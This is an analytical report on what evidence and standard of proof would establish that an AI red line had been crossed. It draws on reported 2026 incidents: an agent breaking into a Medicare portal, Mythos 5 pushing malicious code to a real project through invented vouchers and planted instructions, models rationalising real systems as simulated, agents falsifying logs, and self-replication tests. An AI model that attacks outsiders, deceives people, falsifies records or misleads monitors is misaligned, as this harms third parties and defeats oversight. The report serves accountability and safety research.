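# Standards of proof and evidence for declaring that an AI red line was crossed

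## What it takes to declare that an AI red line was crossed

An AI red line is a prohibition, without exceptions, on a specified AI behaviour or use, such as autonomous cyberattack or self-replication. Scientists, campaigners and UN officials have proposed many red lines since 2024. A red line does little unless some body can decide that someone has crossed it, and that body must settle how sure it needs to be and what evidence it will accept. Courts, weapons inspectors and governments have faced the same problem with other rules for decades. The problem is new for AI, and an incident in Australia in 2026 is a useful place to start.

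Early on 19 June, Australian time, an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser) broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal, which the government agency Services Australia runs. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of past runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address for tip-offs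 from the public, where staff found the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent.

It isn't clear who would have declared, that September, that the agent had crossed a red line. OpenAI had the fullest records but would have been judging itself. Services Australia had confirmed a hole in its own server by 15 September, but that is a technical finding. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "unacceptable", which is a political judgement. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Albanese also promised to seek advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police, but any such offence would be under Australian law. No international body had a mandate to investigate.

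It is also unclear whom the declaration would have been against. OpenAI could answer a charge, as perhaps could the staff who set the task and left the safeguards off, but a model cannot. If the rule had been a treaty duty, the respondent would probably have been the United States, since treaties bind states. Most of the evidence available to any accuser was OpenAI's account of its own logs.

### Where red lines stand in December 2026

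The more basic obstacle was that there was no agreed international rule to apply. The best-supported attempt to create one is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), signed by more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations. Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace laureate, announced it at a UN meeting in September 2025, according to a press release from the French Center for AI Safety (2025). The signatories want governments to agree on red lines that are operational and have "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. They give examples but endorse no specific line, and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats.

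With under four weeks left, governments have not reached such an agreement, though calls for one have grown. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that countries hosting AI needed at a minimum to "come together around agreed red lines", with independent verification. He did not list the lines (Türk (2026), *HRC63*). Two weeks later, the leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures (AFP, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026)). At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed narrow prohibitions that every country could support, such as one on using AI to develop biological weapons. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a more basic step, a common definition of an AI incident. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance,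 global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports both proposals.

The commitments governments have signed are softer. Nine heads of state or government and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It contains commitments on evaluation, incident reporting and whistleblower channels, but no prohibitions.

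States have come closer to negotiating a ban on autonomous weapons than on any other use of AI. On 21 November a UN conference of 128 states agreed to start drafting an instrument over the next two years. Nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a legally binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), but the conference did not agree to them. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed this to American and Russian opposition. Two days later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year, a target well past the Global Call's deadline (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)).

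Binding law covers only some AI red lines. The European Union's AI Act bans certain practices inside the Union, and the biological and chemical weapons conventions bind their parties whatever tools they use. Researchers have drafted AI treaties with procedures for settling disputes, but no state has adopted one. A breach finding is a formal statement that someone violated a red line or treaty duty. A body that wanted to make one about an autonomous cyberattack today would have to work from proposed wording.

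### Each word is a fact to prove

Some red lines are worded specifically enough to test. In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced five red lines in Beijing. The cyberattack red line in its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any system able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

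In the Medicare agent's case, "cyberattacks" looks easy to prove, since OpenAI says the model found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. "Autonomously" is harder. Nothing on the public record suggests that anyone told the agent to break in, but a person set the task, and OpenAI chose to run it without the usual safeguards. The agent's task prompt and logs could prove the charge if the word means "without a human instruction to attack", but the charge probably fails if it means "without human involvement". A finding would most likely fail on "serious", because Albanese reported no evidence of access to personal information, nobody has reported a financial loss, and "equivalent harm" has no unit of measurement.

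Read literally, the phrase "able to" means the line concerns what a system *can* do, so a developer could be in breach without any attack having taken place, and the Medicare incident would count only as an example of the ability. The drafters probably intended this reading, because they wanted methods for testing the lines to be in place before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them. But the deciding body would then have to predict whether the system's attacks would be "serious". It would need capability tests and some argument that an agent which got into a statistics portal could also get into a bank.

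The line on replication is similarly hard to apply. It prohibits any system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The drafters extended it to the creation of new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so someone has to compare the new system's abilities with the original's. Because the wording requires both approval "and" assistance, an agent that had approval to copy itself but needed no help would, strictly, cross the line. An engineer who lets a coding agent launch copies of itself may be allowing this in routine work. Under the line against power seeking, no system should take actions "to unduly increase its power and influence". Whether an increase is undue is more a matter of judgement than of fact, and "to" seems to require proof of purpose.

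The choice of verb in a red line can change who is accused of crossing it. One of the Global Call's examples is a ban on the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". The accused here would be a company, because companies release agents. OpenAI had not released the Medicare agent, so even perfect proof of the hack would not show that the ban was violated, unless giving an internal agent access to the internet counts as release.

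### Four questions that tend to run together

Public argument about an incident usually mixes up four things:

1. What happened?
2. Who is responsible for it?
3. Did it breach the rule?
4. What should follow?

Responsibility was easy to establish in the Medicare case because OpenAI admitted it, which was lucky. When OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, the AI research lab Transluce published its own findings. Transluce reported that agents "appearing to originate from OpenAI" had attempted a crude and unsuccessful hack on a Department of Education site. It also found rogue activity aimed at other agencies, some of it "not clearly attributable to OpenAI" (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). Investigators can therefore be quite sure that an agent probed a website and still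 have little idea whose agent it was.

Whether the conduct breached the rule is partly a question of interpretation, and more logs will not settle what "autonomously" means. The appropriate response depends on the stakes as well as the facts. A regulator might reasonably order a company to suspend an agent on evidence too weak to support a finding against the company, and courts often make similar interim orders. Albanese kept these questions apart fairly well, asking for advice on offences and on a police referral while the technical investigation was still going on. The danger is that confidence in one answer can create unjustified confidence in the next, so a government that is certain about the intrusion may begin to sound certain about the violation.

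### Standard, burden and weight

The *standard of proof* is how sure the deciding body must be before it makes a finding. The *burden of proof* determines which party loses if the evidence does not reach that standard. The *weight* of a piece of evidence is how much it should influence the body, given who produced it, how they could know, and whether anyone else has checked it.

OpenAI's email to Services Australia shows why the weight of evidence needs separate attention, because two statements in it share an author and a date but deserve quite different treatment. OpenAI admitted that its model had got into the server, read portions of internal program files and written a small test file. Companies seldom invent admissions like that, so it deserves a lot of weight. OpenAI also wrote that its review had "found no evidence" of access to patient-level records. This statement served the company's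 interests, and its weight depends on how thoroughly the reviewers searched the "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" that the review spanned.

The IDAIS scientists put the burden of proof on the developer, who must "convincingly demonstrate" that its systems will not cross the red lines. Inconclusive evidence therefore counts against the developer. But this rule is for granting permission in advance, and it doesn't obviously carry over to an accusation after the event, where legal systems normally make the accuser prove the case. The scientists' wording also doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be to count as convincing.

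Lawyers roughly rank standards of proof from weakest to strongest. Reasonable suspicion, near the bottom, requires specific facts rather than just a hunch, and typically justifies opening an inquiry. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a higher standard, which requires reliable information that would lead an ordinarily prudent person to believe the fact. Chemical weapons inspectors have made findings on this standard. (The Paris Declaration also uses the phrase "reasonable grounds", but to describe the concerns that whistleblowers may raise without fear of retaliation.) Civil courts mostly use the balance of probabilities, which means that the fact is more likely than not. American courts use an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, for some graver civil matters. Criminal convictions require the highest standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt.

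Only the balance of probabilities converts naturally into a number, anything over 50%. Courts rarely attach percentages to the other standards, because evidence seldom justifies a precise figure and because a court that announced it convicts at 95% would be announcing that it accepts some rate of wrongful convictions. Avoiding numbers hides a problem with rules that have many elements. Suppose a body is 75% sure of each of three independent facts, say that there was a cyberattack, that it was autonomous and that the harm was serious. Each fact meets the balance of probabilities, but the probability that all three hold is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, so the line was more likely *not* crossed. Courts generally apply the standard to each element separately and accept this result. A body drafting rules for AI could apply it to all the elements together instead, but it would have to say so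 beforehand.

### The evidence there is to weigh

The kinds of evidence that recur in AI cases bear on different words of a rule. If a rule says "able to", the natural proof is a repeatable evaluation, a test that another team can run again on the same model. Incident logs record what an agent did and what the target machine received. They are the best evidence of what happened, especially when two parties kept them independently, as OpenAI and Services Australia may have done. Internal documents, such as the record OpenAI's security team had made by 12 August, show what a company knew and when, which matters more for deciding responsibility than for establishing what happened. Insider testimony can reveal that such documents exist or explain what they leave out.

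Interpretability evidence is the least familiar kind of evidence. Researchers draw it from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while working, rather than from its words or actions. In principle, it could help establish an agent's purpose, for instance by showing whether the Medicare agent represented the portal as off limits while breaking into it. No court has a settled practice for weighing this evidence.

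The developer initially holds nearly all of this evidence, apart from the target's own logs, and it can be lost. In July, OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that fifteen state attorneys general responded by demanding that the evidence be preserved. In the Medicare case, nobody could have made that demand in time, because Services Australia, which ran the server, didn't know for almost three months that it had any evidence to keep.

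## Test results that others can repeat: the UK cyber tests of July 2026

A government that tests AI models itself keeps its own records and can repeat the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that looks for dangerous abilities in new models, was testing seven in late July 2026 when one began attacking strangers on the internet. AISI published its counts and later tried to reproduce the behaviour, so the case shows roughly how much a repeatable test can prove.

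The tests compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In each run, an AI agent had to find a protected piece of data inside the network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent took action on the live internet that was outside its task, and AISI catalogued 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs.

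In the worst run, Mythos 5 targeted a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code, invented people to vouch for the code, and pressed the maintainer to accept it. It also sent messages to real people and hid instructions where other people's AI coding tools might read them. An outside developer publicly flagged the malicious code, and the maintainer never accepted it. AISI found no resulting harm.

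AISI's test setup contributed to this behavior. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full capabilities. Some task prompts also mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of the 10 runs with such a prompt, which are not the same 10 runs as the ones with internet actions. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents under these conditions attacked real targets. That is a fair criticism of the risk AISI took, but the conditions don't fully explain the conduct. In some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still behaved this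 way, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

AISI said it could not determine how likely such behaviour was in other settings, and that it was not certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

### Proving an act and estimating a rate

The act is well proved. AISI had the agent's transcripts, GitHub (the site that hosted the project) confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service, and at least two people outside AISI dealt with the malicious code. If a red line prohibited an AI system from attacking uninvolved people, this one run would be enough to answer the first of the four questions, what happened, and nobody would need to make a model do it again.

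Tests need repeating when the rule, or the argument about it, concerns something more general than one event. If a red line is worded "able to", one clear success proves the ability, and further runs show only how reliable it is. Failures prove much less, since a model that fails forty times may succeed on the next try or with a better prompt. Testers would need to measure how often a behavior occurs to apply a rule against systems that *tend* to attack outsiders, or to support any claim that a newer model is safer than an older one.

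AISI can repeat its own test to guard against a fluke, but the repeat carries over any mistakes in AISI's design. If another laboratory reproduces the result with its own software, scenarios and graders, the agreement is much harder to attribute to one team's choices. A second team can also usefully read the same transcripts, which tests the interpretation of the event but adds no evidence about how often it occurs.

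### What nine runs in 43 can show

Nine runs in 43 is 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's one run in 35 is about 3%. If the runs were independent, the 95% intervals, roughly the ranges of true rates that fit the counts reasonably well, would be about 11% to 35% for the first and under 1% to about 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The other five models took no out-of-scope actions in 44 runs between them. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a rough upper limit on the true rate, here about 7%. If the true rate were 7%, 44 clean runs would happen only about 4% of the time. But this pools five different models. If the runs were split evenly, each model had about nine, and nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 28%. The interval for Mythos 5 starts at 11%, so the July tests can't show that any particular one of the five had a lower true rate than Mythos 5.

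The bigger problem is that the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had set up. Later agents found and used these. Coming across a ready-made fake account is different from having to think of making one. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent.

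If, for illustration, four of the nine runs went wrong only because of such leftovers, leaving those four out would give five in 39, or 13%, with an interval from about 6% to 27%. If more of the nine depended on leftovers, the evidence would be closer to that of a single event. The usual formula assumes the runs are independent, so the interval of 11% to 35% makes the evidence look more precise than it is.

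Whether the contaminated runs should count depends on the question. They distort a measure of how a model behaves when starting fresh. But agents outside a laboratory share an internet with other agents, so it also matters how often an agent picks up what another has left behind. The July tests mixed fresh runs with contaminated ones, and sound prompts with faulty ones, so 21% is an average over conditions that AISI never meant to combine.

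### The October replays

A replay runs a model again from a recorded point in an incident, sometimes with details changed, to see whether it acts the same way. In October, AISI published replays of the worst run. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their earlier work into a summary and continue from it. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. Another AI model simulated the internet, so nothing the agent did reached anyone.

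The team ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of added information, from none to all 16 pieces. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. When the team asked it separately, with about four pieces added, it answered more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When the team then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

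These numbers are easier to interpret than the July ones. Every replay started from the same point and no replay could affect another, so 25 out of 25 supports a true rate of at least about 87%. But that rate applies only to an agent that has already chosen its target and prepared its code. It doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 gets to that point. "Attack" here also includes preparing one, which is a looser definition than a prosecutor would want.

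Within those limits, the replays bear on an obvious defence, that the agent attacked only because it lacked information about its target. If that were the cause, supplying the information should have stopped it, and mostly it didn't. A defender could reply that real operators put limits in the task instructions, where they would presumably carry more authority than in a summary of past work. Järviniemi and colleagues concede that limits would often be there, though they still find the three attacks concerning. (What the model believed about its target is a separate and harder problem.)

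The same team also ran a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave a model a cybersecurity challenge, an in-scope target, and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
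| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The 60% for Mythos 5 is consistent with July's 21% because the tests differed. In July, AISI counted out-of-scope actions of any kind by agents that started fresh on two ranges. The October scenarios all began after a string of failures, when an agent is most likely to look for another way in. Each rate applies only to a particular model in a particular test, so it would be wrong to say that "Mythos 5 attacks outsiders 60% of the time."

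Independence is still a concern here, though a smaller one, because the 500 runs are five attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario tend to have similar results. If all 500 runs were independent, the confidence interval around 60% would be about 56% to 64%. If the five attempts at each scenario always agreed, there would in effect be only 100 runs, and the interval would widen to about 50% to 69%. Mythos 5 is clearly worse than the others in either case.

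### A second laboratory

Anthropic published its own assessment on 23 October, the same day as AISI's. It covered the same nine runs and also discussed the eight less serious ones. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of those eight, Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the password of the evaluation computer, and that in five it tried to plant instructions for AI systems that might review its code. Anthropic rated the incident as comparable in seriousness to one in its own testing, which it had disclosed in September. This admission deserves some weight because it goes against Anthropic's own interest. But the two organisations read the same transcripts, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they shared and discussed findings as they went. Their agreement about what happened is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that had not communicated.

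Anthropic has also run its own simulations, which come closer to a reproduction. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that one Anthropic assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. AISI's figures for attempts to deliver malicious code were 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 60% for Mythos 5. The scenarios and definitions of harm differ, so the numbers needn't match. Both organizations found that the newer model behaved better, but how much better remains unclear. A body that had seen only AISI's figure might have concluded that the problem was fixed, even though Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions in nearly a third of Anthropic's runs.

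The two also disagree about the reason for the improvement. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, whereas AISI can't rule out that newer models are better at noticing when someone is testing them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is well placed to judge between them. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR conduct an independent review, and it has since been sharing the transcripts with METR. METR would again be rereading one set of records, but it has less at stake than either the developer or the laboratory whose test went wrong.

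### Why a repeat can mislead

A model that recognises a test can distort the result in either direction. If it thinks everything around it is simulated, it may do things it wouldn't do to real people, and the test overstates the danger. It may also behave better because it suspects that testers are watching its conduct, in which case the test understates the danger. AISI found signs of both. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models did in simulated tests that AISI ran before its release, but it is hard to know how much of that difference arose because the model recognised the simulation. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as intended)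 in only 2% of runs, while the newer and better-behaved Anthropic models raised it far more often.

More realistic simulations help only up to a point. *Investigating models for misalignment*, an earlier AISI study of other Claude models, describes a simulated workplace realistic enough that models couldn't reliably tell real tasks from the same tasks run in the simulation. When prompted, they could still tell alignment tests from ordinary use, because the tasks themselves revealed the test. Any test for a red line has this weakness, because it has to give the model a chance to do the forbidden thing. So if a company answers an accusation by rerunning the scenario and getting a clean result, that result should count for little unless the company can also show that the model didn't recognise the scenario as a test.

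An outside body can repeat a test only while the developer gives it access to the same version of the model. The drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 shows how much can change between two models with nearly the same name, so rerunning the July challenge on the newer one would reveal little about the older. Companies also retire models, after which nobody outside can test them. Mythos 5 was never on general sale, and Anthropic offers it through an invitation-only programme, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports. eWeek's headline is about Anthropic's decision to keep its latest Claude model out of British pre-release testing.

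Settings that look trivial can also change a result. Opus 4.8 filled its context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once, in 153 of its 200 runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues think its 8% result might have been higher in longer tests. If they had published only the percentage, readers would have thought Opus 4.8 was about as safe as GPT-5.6 Sol. They also used an Anthropic model, Opus 5, both to run the simulations and to classify the behavior of the tested models, including Anthropic's own. This doesn't necessarily bias the results, but a second laboratory would want to try a different grader.

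No one can or should repeat the original July test exactly. AISI no longer gives agents open internet access by default, and GitHub has helped it remove what the agents left behind. Others can repeat the test only in simulation, and agents may recognise that the simulation isn't real.

### The Fudan replication claim

Researchers had already used a repeated test to declare a red line crossed. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave two models with downloadable weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, software that let them run commands on a computer, and told them to replicate themselves. Each model had ten trials. Llama produced a live, separate copy of itself in five, and Qwen did so in nine.

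With only ten trials, the confidence interval for five successes runs from about 24% to 76%, and the interval for nine runs from about 60% to 98%. These overlap, so the trials don't establish that Qwen was better at the task. A red line worded "able to" doesn't need a larger sample, however, because one genuine success would show that it was crossed.

The weak point is that the trials may not have tested what the line forbids. The Beijing scientists' wording covers a system that can copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". In Fudan's trials, people had asked for the copy and supplied a machine that already held the model's weights and could run a second copy. A model that can copy itself on request could probably also do it unasked, but that doesn't show that it could get hold of a computer of its own, pay for it and keep running when somebody tried to shut it down. The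 trials didn't test those steps, which are what make replication frightening.

AISI's *RepliBench*, which Sid Black and colleagues published in April 2025, tested the steps separately. It has 20 families of tasks covering four abilities: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a secured system, installing a copy on new hardware, and persisting there. The five leading models of the time could do many of the steps, such as renting cloud computers and writing programs that spread themselves, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. *RepliBench* concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving fast. This conclusion and the Fudan result can both be right, because Fudan had shown only that two models could copy themselves under easy conditions, although its paper's title claimed more. *RepliBench*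 tested models that are now more than a year and a half old, so it is no evidence that a current model would fail.

Fudan's test did have one great advantage over AISI's, because anyone with the hardware can still download the same two models and check its results. Anyone who doubts the figures for Mythos 5 has to ask Anthropic for access.

### The minimum record

A body that receives a test result as evidence of a breach needs enough detail to judge the test and, if possible, to run it again. On the experience of these cases, the tester should supply at least the following:

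1. The exact version of the model, the date, the reasoning setting, the limits on length, and which safeguards were on or off.
2. Every prompt in full, including any that turned out to be faulty, and a list of what the agent could reach.
3. The number of runs for each model under each condition, with the clean runs included.
4. Anything that could have passed from one run to another, such as accounts, files or public messages, and the order in which the runs took place.
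5. The definition of a violation, written before the runs began, along with who or what applied it and how often a person checked the grading.
6. The complete transcripts, with a chain of custody (a record of who held them at each moment), and any matching records from outsiders such as GitHub.
7. How often the model remarked that it might be in a simulation or a test, and what it did in those runs.
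8. A commitment from the developer to keep that version available to another tester until the case is over.

A tester can write down the first seven without help. The eighth requires cooperation from the company that stands to lose from the result, so a treaty or a law would have to mandate that cooperation.

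## Logs, model statements and interpretability evidence: Anthropic's incident inquiry

A developer that tests its own models usually also investigates what goes wrong. Anthropic did so in the summer of 2026, after Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Its staff tried four ways to establish what the models had known at the time, and within six weeks they retracted part of their first answer.

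Irregular, an outside company, had built the tests. Each one gave a model a fictional scenario and a hidden piece of data to retrieve from a target machine. The prompts told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and no prompt limited where the model could search. In its September assessment, Anthropic described four incidents:

| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
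|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used one system's leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Lost its assigned target, attacked neighbouring machines and got into one company's system | Part of a sealed replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
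| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted an account | A real company that belonged to the exercise |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Tried to abandon a task it had broken, couldn't, and then broke into a third party's machine | Part of the exercise |

### A search that missed an incident

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported a week later that staff had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. To disclose quickly, they had relied on an AI agent to search the runs, and it missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering transcripts for METR to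 review. The set contained the Opus 4.6 incident, which dated from January, so Anthropic had published the wrong number of incidents and the wrong starting date.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

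That is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time, so finding them is weak evidence about how many others it missed. The staff who designed the search also knew what those four looked like. They could have measured the miss rate directly by asking an outsider to plant invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and counting how many the search found. Even then, a transcript search can't find incidents in runs that nobody recorded.

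A model used to read the logs can also be misled by the reasoning recorded in them. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, a Claude model that reviews transcripts after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When staff removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The larger search did catch this incident, so it wasn't misled in the same way. Still, anyone who uses a model to search for breaches should run the search at least once with the suspect model's reasoning hidden.

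Agents can also falsify logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face attack, found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents. Records that a model cannot access, such as PyPI's account of the upload, are the best protection. Investigators can't rely on victims to supply them, since the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing.

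As with OpenAI's email to Services Australia, Anthropic's admissions deserve more trust than its assurances. Its July mistake made its record look better than it was, though nothing suggests this was deliberate. For an initial eight weeks, Anthropic has since given METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with METR. METR had published no findings on the four incidents by early December.

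The terms of such reviews vary a good deal. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate and supplied a fuller set of transcripts only after METR pointed out gaps. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers need to know these terms before treating a review as independent confirmation.

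### What the models believed

The logs prove the intrusions, which might be enough for a red line that forbids unauthorised access. But a rule against *deceiving* people or *deliberately* attacking them also requires proof of a state of mind, and the same intrusion could be an honest mistake, a reckless act or an intentional one.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model in a test). It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. In September it withdrew the claim, saying it had been too confident about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thought the models had reasoned in a biased way by explaining away inconvenient evidence, and had recklessly pursued their task despite possible harm.

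The change had little to do with new facts about the Mythos 5 run. The July report had already mentioned a passage in which the model called publishing the package on the real internet "NOT okay" and then reasoned its way out of that concern. The same transcript had therefore supported two quite different findings about the model's state of mind, and Anthropic needed other methods to choose between them.

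### Reading the reasoning

Anthropic's main method was to read the reasoning that Claude models write out between actions. At action 81 of nearly 1,900, Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it concluded that the internet was probably simulated, and it never seriously tested this. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

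Anthropic checked whether the model could have recognised the evidence as real. Staff showed each output from the run separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In its reasoning during the original run, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real only three times, for about 1% of actions. It treated the evidence as simulated for 72% of actions and did not address the question for the other 27%.

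The comparison is slightly unfair, because the copies had been asked the question and the original had not. But even among the actions where the original took a position, it labelled under 2% real. A better defence is that the prompt wrongly told the original it had no internet access, and the copies hadn't read that prompt. An agent that trusts its operator will naturally read ambiguous evidence to fit what the operator said. This probably explains part of the gap, but the excuse gets weaker as evidence accumulates, and Mythos 5 had seen a great deal of it by the time it was hunting for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. The 79% shows that the model could recognise the evidence, which in legal terms supports "should have known" much better than "knew".

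Models also leave things out of their reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used it. Anthropic says its tests of the newer Mythos 5 revealed the same kind of weakness. If a model's reasoning mentions no doubts, that is therefore poor evidence that it had none.

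### Questioning a copy

Anthropic asked a model about its conduct by cutting off a transcript at a chosen point, inserting a question from a human and collecting the model's answers. This resembles questioning a witness, except that the answers come from a new run of the model, which is given the transcript up to that point.

Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, its copies acknowledged possible real-world effects in as many as 88% of answers, but this fell to near zero by the time it published the package. Anthropic took the early answers as a sign that the model had knowingly risked harm. However, in replays that began slightly earlier, copies acknowledged such effects in only 10% of answers to a similar question, so the answers depend heavily on how and when the question is asked.

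Admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when staff described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When a copy had admitted that harm was possible and staff asked why it was continuing, 56% of the time it switched to saying it was certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions only 7% of the time. At least some of these answers can't have been honest reports of what the model believed, but the answers don't show which.

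Opus 4.7 is an easier case. When asked, it said 89% of the time that its target was a real company, which matches what it wrote during the attack. It also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When staff followed up by asking who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had none. A lawyer would object that the follow-up question was leading. The concession shows that the model could recognise the problem when someone pointed it out, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model had in mind during the attack.

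### Replays with edited evidence

Replays measure what a model does, so they depend less on its honesty. Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 run from shortly before the decision to upload and added clearer signs that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates. At one restart point, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued to act outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without these signs.

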